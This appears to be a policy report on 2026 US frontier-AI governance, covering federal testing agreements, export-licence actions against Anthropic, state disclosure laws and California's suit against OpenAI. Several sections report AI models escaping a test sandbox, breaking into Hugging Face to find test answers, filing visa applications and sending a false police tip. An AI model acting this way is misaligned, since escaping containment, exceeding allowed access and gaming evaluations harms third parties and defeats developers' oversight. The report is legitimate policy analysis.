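By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. Its agreements cover tests before and after launch and allow work in classified settings with specialists from other agencies. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. In Tarn's case, testers would receive the model without the filter that blocks most hacking requests, so they could measure the full ability an attacker would have if the filter failed or a thief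 stole the weights. The number of evaluations gives little idea of how thorough they were, and the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing results.

Five leading American developers have struck such bargains with the government, although Hall and Soskice's account of Britain raised doubts about them. The government can easily reopen these agreements, as it did when, according to NIST, the centre renegotiated the existing ones to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

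The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has run the centre since, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The centre also has very little money for testing the products of some of the world's richest companies. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

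The White House has also become more involved in running the centre. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials, but their account agrees with The Information's.

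Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Developers may also have more reason to expect consequences for refusing a test if the testers answer to the White House, which can influence contracts, export decisions and policy on data centres. A technical agency that only measures models has few ways to reward or punish a company.

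The centre has also published less about its tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a June Wall Street Journal story that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The Associated Press says the centre has stopped publishing its research, which slightly overstates the change. The gap that matters for the public is in results on American models. NIST still lists other new work from the centre, including practices for handling incidents during training and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. A draft guide to measuring how much AI increases what people can do is open for comment until February 2027.

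### A framework that few people have read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told the news site Axios that they had met the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but the White House would not reveal what the framework contained. On 4 August officials went through it with invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

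The White House does not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose own institute tests American models before release.

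The order classifies the benchmark, presumably because leaked questions could let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold, and might give attackers ideas. Those are good reasons for secrecy, but they hardly apply to the procedure. A company could know how officials choose trusted partners, or how it can challenge a designation, without learning anything about the tests. The order does not require the government to publish the framework, but it does not classify the framework as a whole either.

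Secrecy also affects competition. In September a coalition from left and right called for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Review before release matters especially for these developers because anyone can download their models once they are published, yet they are the least likely to know what the review involves. The meetings touched on open models, and Nvidia, whose chief executive argues for them, had staff there. But Nvidia is a chip company with close access to the president, so it is poorly placed to represent small developers who have none.

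Developers were giving the government early access before the framework existed. OpenAI worked closely with officials before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini suggests that the August meeting was meant to formalise such contacts. If so, the framework put into writing a practice that had developed soon after officials showed, in Anthropic's case, that they could take a model off the market.

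### Goals for the industry

The government also tells developers what it wants from them. WilmerHale lists three pillars of the AI Action Plan's drive for "global AI dominance": faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The plan promises developers more resources, such as data centres and nuclear power, and seeks to improve how federal agencies buy AI. It also calls for systems that are "secure by design". Developers can ignore these aims, but they then forgo much of the help.

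The government can steer developers more precisely through its purchasing. On 5 June 2026, three days after the executive order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry so that their staff can use the most advanced models widely, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These safety goals apply only to what the government buys, though a company may find it cheaper to build one model to that standard than to build a separate one for the government. WilmerHale expects parts of the voluntary framework to enter contracts in the same way.

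The administration became more demanding in the autumn, after AI systems repeatedly escaped their developers' control. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how officials would monitor it. He then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its co-chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel director and a senior Pentagon official.

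The force took its first action on 9 October, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its models, while under test, had submitted twenty visa applications through a public form on the department's website. Philadelphia police had received a false tip about a murder from another Anthropic test. None of the applications was processed, and the model had not broken into the department's systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the force nonetheless announced that all AI companies must now disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, a process it said "is not optional".

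This resembles a disclosure duty, but the statement named no penalty and cited no statute, only national security and a memorandum of understanding that the administration had obtained from the frontier developers. A company that kept quiet would therefore break no new law, though it would offend the heads of a consumer protection agency and of the intelligence services, and a Pentagon official whose department is a large customer. Gold describes the directive as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over developers. Trump's officials were demanding reports again after nearly two years without Biden's reporting duty, but on a weaker legal basis and about accidents instead of test results.

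### Proposals in Congress

Congress could give any of these arrangements a firmer legal basis. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 show how much its members disagree about which policy instrument to use.

| Proposal | Main instrument | Stage by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) | Mandated testing of certain models before deployment | A bill in the House |
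| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 | Transparency and assessment frameworks, with security testing of frontier models | A discussion draft |
| H.R. 9363, in a committee version of June 2026 | A government testing centre established by statute | A proposed substitute text |

The Civil Rights Act would change the law most for the developers it covers, because they could no longer refuse an evaluation. As its title suggests, it mainly addresses discrimination, so it would not simply make the NSA's cyber review mandatory. The Great American Act is closer in subject to the executive order. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a draft that would outline frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing.

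The administration has so far renamed the testing centre and changed its tasks as it pleased. H.R. 9363 would make that harder by giving the centre a basis in statute. The House Science Committee's version (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days of the bill becoming law. Congress would still have to fund the centre adequately, and the president could still appoint a compliant director.

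The administration also wants a federal law, but its reason is to replace state AI rules. Its National Policy Framework of March 2026 recommends that Congress adopt a single national approach, and an executive order of December 2025 had already aimed to counter state AI laws. Members of Congress who want compulsory testing can therefore bargain for it, since the White House needs their votes to replace the states' rules.

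## Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026: an export licence and a delayed launch

Executive Order 14409 leaves early government access to new models voluntary. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI cut back the launch of its new model at officials' request. These two cases are the main evidence for the charge that the United States now licenses frontier models without a statute authorising it.

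### The letter of 12 June

The two models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic built Fable, the version for the general public, on top of Mythos and added safeguards to block Mythos's hacking abilities (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the text.

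The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not apply to American users, but Anthropic could not quickly tell which customers were American, so it disabled both models worldwide that night. Its older models stayed available.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon took its concerns to the government. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

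Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It had seen a demonstration that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal method of defeating them. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such attacks, so requiring perfect resistance would block every new frontier model.

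That last argument is strong against a rule that forbids any bypass at all, but weaker against the narrower worry that a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is better at hacking. The comparison with GPT-5.5 also covers only the flaws in one demonstration. Still, Anthropic had followed the voluntary system by letting government testers in before release, and their work did not protect it from a shutdown afterwards.

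### Lifting the controls

Opposition to the order grew quickly. By 14 June, more than 120 security and technology professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it, PYMNTS reported in *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Many defenders use such models to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Lutnick partly lifted the licence requirement on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described intense daily talks before the decision. Organisations on an attached list could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and reserved the right to change the list at any time or tighten the licence rules again.

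The department dropped the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, and had added safeguards against the weakness Amazon's researchers had found. Some routine work, including coding and debugging, was now handed from Fable to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes customers' complaints of worse performance within days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

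### Whether remote use is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company, usually in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly against sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. No earlier letter had covered foreigners everywhere.

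The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for extending a rule about those countries to all foreigners, regardless of country or use.

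Both grounds also depend on an export taking place. If Anthropic sent Mythos's weights abroad, it would probably be exporting technology. But a customer in Toronto who types a question and receives an answer never sees the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

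For foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California counts as exporting it to her home country. But the regulation refers to a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a chat with a model is one, because the department decided in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

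The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival puts a very large number of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay argues that this risk should not turn a model's answers into a release. It compares them to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which the rules leave out of deemed exports even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The comparison is weaker if distilling a model is much easier than reconstructing a program, and the essay does not settle whether it is.

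The department's case was strongest where Anthropic's foreign staff handled the weights directly. Yet those employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and start-up with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond the export statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted a judge to undo. Courts seldom decide new questions within three weeks, so customers will find it hard to challenge a legal theory that officials can apply and drop in that time.

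### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It had shown officials the model and its plans beforehand, and it limited the launch at their request. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning a launch open to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, and OpenAI made the launch the next day.

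Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Semafor called the partners "government-approved".

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Export licence | Request to limit the launch |
| Legal form | A letter citing a statute and a regulation, with criminal and civil penalties | No published order and no stated penalty |
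| Stage | After release | Before general release |
| Notice | Shutdown on the evening the letter arrived; the two sides dispute how much warning came earlier | Talks before the launch |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody for two weeks, then listed organisations for Mythos only | A small group of partners from the first day |
| Length | 19 days for Fable; 14 days before Lutnick's first exemptions for Mythos | 13 days |

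The delays were of similar length, but Anthropic's was more disruptive because it withdrew a product that customers had built services on, while OpenAI postponed one that few people had used. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing that month, and Kahn thought the order might make investors wonder whether officials would keep singling out its models.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

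The gap in treatment has an obvious possible explanation, which is that the administration disliked Anthropic. The two had been fighting since February.

Until then Anthropic had shown several signs of being a domestic champion. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, the company held a top secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The quarrel began that autumn. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law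 had not foreseen the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation, which is meant for suppliers whose products could expose the military to spying or sabotage, followed in early March.

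Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and by the autumn it had won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials had produced after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company it portrayed as a saboteur. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

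The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed on 25 September, ruling for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing authorised security work. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and exclude it from defence contracts, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that they would grant the request because the court has overturned rulings in favour of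 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Some of the Pentagon's defenders base their argument more on control than on sabotage. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot base its plans on a supplier who reserves a say over lawful operations. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to make contractors cut ties with Anthropic in work unrelated to the military, which Hegseth's announcement also demanded.

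### Was Anthropic singled out?

Lin's finding makes a hostile motive in June more plausible but cannot prove one, because it concerns different officials acting under a different law more than three months earlier. Not all of the government was hostile, either. Federal testers had just helped to check Fable's safeguards, and other officials were discussing how to use Mythos.

Two facts support a security motive. The warning came from Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, so it had little to gain from inventing a problem. Officials also held back OpenAI, which had signed a contract for classified Pentagon systems just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. If officials had acted only out of disfavour towards Anthropic, GPT-5.6 should have launched on time. However, the OpenAI delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because by 26 June officials had faced two weeks of criticism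 for treating one company differently, and restricting a second was one way to answer that criticism.

Anthropic may also have invited attention by keeping the first Mythos from general release because of the danger and then advertising the safeguards on Fable. One security researcher quoted by Kahn said that a government will eventually believe a company that calls its product a munition in every press release. Ball, the former White House adviser, could not tell whether this was a legal campaign against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

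GPT-5.6 is a poor comparison because it had not been released. Officials can delay an unreleased model by asking, but a public model with a reported weakness may seem to need faster action. GPT-5.5 would be a fairer comparison because it was already public and, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws. No letter to OpenAI about GPT-5.5 has come to light. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, this is the best evidence so far of unequal treatment, though Anthropic has the most reason to make the claim.

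On present evidence, the security concern better explains why officials acted. Bad relations may explain why they chose a letter backed by criminal penalties, when a request was enough for OpenAI two weeks later.

Internal government records could settle much of this. On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick a list of questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which asks whether the department had measured other public models against the same standard and what it found. The members didn't say so, but the answers would test both explanations. The security explanation would be harder to believe if officials had seen the same results from GPT-5.5 and done nothing, while Anthropic's account would be harder to believe if Fable had done much worse.

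The members also asked when anyone first raised the problem with the company, whether officials had requested a voluntary pause, and who did the technical evaluations. A record of repeated warnings that Anthropic ignored would justify a tougher instrument. An evaluation dated after 12 June would count against the department, as the late memorandum did against the Pentagon. Future cases will also help in judging the department's decision, particularly if someone finds a similar weakness in a released model whose developer is on good terms with the White House.

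### The case that this is licensing

The Anthropic letter was licensing in the ordinary sense, although the Commerce Department's power to demand a licence is in doubt. The term "de facto licensing" better describes OpenAI's wait for a go-ahead.

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress in August, connects the two cases. He argues that officials now influence what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and that these decisions together have the effect of a licence. No published rule obliges a developer to accept them, but every developer saw what happened to Anthropic, so a request from officials now carries an implied threat. Conner worries more about how the power could be used next. A president could give his own party's campaign early access to a new model, or hold back a company whose competitor his family has invested in, and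 keep both decisions secret.

Ball reached the same conclusion earlier, from the right. Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June, he recalled arguing when Trump signed the executive order that its voluntary programme was really involuntary. He saw the two cases as confirmation. The law professors Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had called the cancelled signing of the order in May "governance by phone call".

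Most of these critics accept that the government should have some power. Conner grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model. On the night it shut down its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair statutory process.

The reply to the charge is that the companies agreed. Within days of the executive order, OpenAI promised to give the government early access. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it. These statements came before the letter of 12 June, so fear of an export order cannot explain them. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) gives two ordinary commercial reasons for them: companies that take part can help write the terms, and a voluntary system is the best argument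 against a compulsory one. OpenAI also defended the limited preview of GPT-5.6 as a "short-term step" and the surest way to a broad launch.

But agreeing to a programme in general does not mean agreeing to each delay. OpenAI accepted the limit on GPT-5.6 two weeks after a competitor had lost its best product overnight, and it told the public that the news was bad and that such reviews were not sustainable. It also waited for a go-ahead that it would not have needed if the choice had been its own, although it may have done so only to stay on good terms with officials. A refusal would make it easier to judge whether developers consent freely, but no leading developer has openly launched a model against the government's wishes since June.

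### Pressure through purchasing

Tillipman, who studies government contracts, thinks people arguing over licensing overlook a less visible source of pressure, government purchasing. The big developers already sell to the government and want to sell more. An agency needs no licensing power to favour bidders whose models have been through the government's review. It can make the review a condition of bidding or give extra marks for it. Tillipman expects the extra marks to come first and to matter more initially, because they change what companies do before anyone announces a requirement.

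Preferences of this kind tend to become requirements. The federal programme for checking the security of cloud services began as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition of selling to them, and was eventually written into statute. Something similar is happening with AI. The Energy Department already treats compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles as material to winning a contract and getting paid. The security memorandum that Trump issued in June directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of acting against its AI policies.

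The pressure can reach companies that have never dealt with the government. Suppose an engineering firm uses a model from Tarn, the fictional developer, in software it supplies to the Energy Department. The firm must certify that it meets the contract's AI terms, and it risks a fraud claim if the certificate is false. It will want Tarn to accept the same terms, and Tarn must then agree or lose the customer. Outsiders would not know about this unless one of them published the contract.

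Suppliers have resisted government demands. Defence contractors delayed a set of cybersecurity rules for years, and the technology industry won a shorter review period in the executive order. Anthropic went further than either by keeping the two restrictions that the Pentagon had told it to drop, and it lost its Pentagon contracts.

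## California, New York and Illinois: disclosure and audit laws

Three American states now regulate the developers whose models the federal government tests by agreement. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first of these frontier AI laws in September 2025, followed by Kathy Hochul of New York in December 2025 and J.B. Pritzker of Illinois in July 2026. All three laws require disclosure, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, but none makes developers get permission before releasing a model.

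In 2024, before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It included a "kill switch" requirement, under which developers had to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, which is also limited to those models. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach".

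New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul responded by proposing a near copy of California's SB 53, which California had already changed significantly at developers' request, City & State New York (2025) reported. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones.

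### What developers must do

Illinois adopted the same thresholds as California and New York, 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. All three laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the computing threshold, which partly addresses Ball's objection about reasoning models. The revenue threshold determines which developers are "large" and therefore have heavier duties.

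Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, trains a successor model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations while earning $400 million a year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires Tarn to publish a short report with the model, listing its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Tarn must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state would need another law to fine Tarn for skipping its report. Civil penalties under the New York and Illinois laws also apply only to large developers.

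Once its revenue passes $500 million, Tarn must also publish a safety framework describing how it looks for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects the model's weights and manages its own internal use of the model. The framework covers the risk of catastrophic incidents, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. To count as catastrophic, an incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. Tarn must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use every three months.

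Tarn writes its own framework but must follow it. If it promises that specialists will attack each new model for four weeks before launch, stopping after two could cost it up to $1 million. It could instead change the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. So these laws can make a company's own tests compulsory, but the state does not choose the tests or set a pass mark.

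| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | From the start | From the start | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly from 2028 |
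| Whistleblower protection | Ban on retaliation, anonymous channel, right to sue | None in the act | Ban on retaliation, anonymous channel |
| Statement filed before operating | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a developer at the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales, so fines alone will not deter a leading developer. California's whistleblower rules may matter more. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. However, these rules protect only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger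 would have to rely on general employment law.

### Checking the texts for a licence

All three laws let a developer publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a model, and none requires an official to read the report first.

One clause in the New York and Illinois acts resembles licensing but amounts to registration under the test that Guha and colleagues proposed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same words. The statement must give names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about the model's safety, and neither act gives officials the power to reject a complete statement. A company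 that fails to file risks a fine of $1,000 a day. New York's new office, part of its Department of Financial Services, may add reporting requirements by rule, but an approval step would go well beyond the reporting and publication that the clause mentions.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. CSIS reports that New York's original bill had earlier included the same requirement, but fierce opposition forced its removal. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it.

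The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the Illinois text, the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, although Morrison Foerster describes these as safety audits of models. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. The auditor would still catch a developer that promised four weeks of testing and did two. In California, that shortfall would be discovered only through a whistleblower, an investigation or the company's own admission.

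### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the public still has little information about how well companies comply. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, is due to produce its first anonymised report on incidents in 2027.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), presents SB 53 as a way to ease what is in effect the Collingridge dilemma, because the law should produce the evidence that legislators lack. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check what they disclose.

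Singer and colleagues write that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that takes over AI research. The state is still deciding basic matters, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The statute lets the Office of Emergency Services review the reports it receives but states no right to inspect a model, so officials have little to check those reports against.

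One of the study's writers has since joined that same state office and another has joined Anthropic. Ball, who advised on the study, now works for OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 exposed a larger gap. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyber-attacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network, and reached one with internet access.

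They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test. They broke in using stolen credentials and other methods, and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to OpenAI's testing.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation whose launch federal officials had held back in June. Another was more capable and still unreleased. A release licence would not have prevented the attack, because it arose from a test inside the company. Only a development licence, which Anderljung and colleagues also considered, would have applied at that stage.

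KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the incident. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it makes an exception for evaluations. In KQED's view, the exception applied. However, the law exempts only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. Prosecutors could argue that the exception did not apply, but they would still have to show deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so it would also be unclear whether their 72-hour reporting deadline applied.

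### California's suit against OpenAI

The attorneys general of Iowa and Alabama responded even though neither state has a frontier law. On 3 August, the Iowa attorney general led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. California was already investigating OpenAI when it subpoenaed the company on 30 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

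On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

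The suit relies on older and broader laws than SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the subpoena produced information that a year of disclosure duties had not. The count gives little indication of how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

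*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with Bonta's office. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos also broke out of an isolated system, although a researcher had challenged it to do so. But OpenAI's defence could help Bonta, because a danger that every laboratory knows about is easier to call foreseeable. It also does not address the charge that OpenAI misled people.

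Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it is linked to. Each would need to commit 200 violations for their combined penalties to equal the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and, most importantly, wants the court to order changes to how it works. Those orders could look much like licence conditions, but a judge would impose them after the damage, and only on OpenAI. However, OpenAI can contest the evidence in court and appeal, which no developer could easily do when federal officials asked it to delay a launch.

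### Federal attempts to override the states

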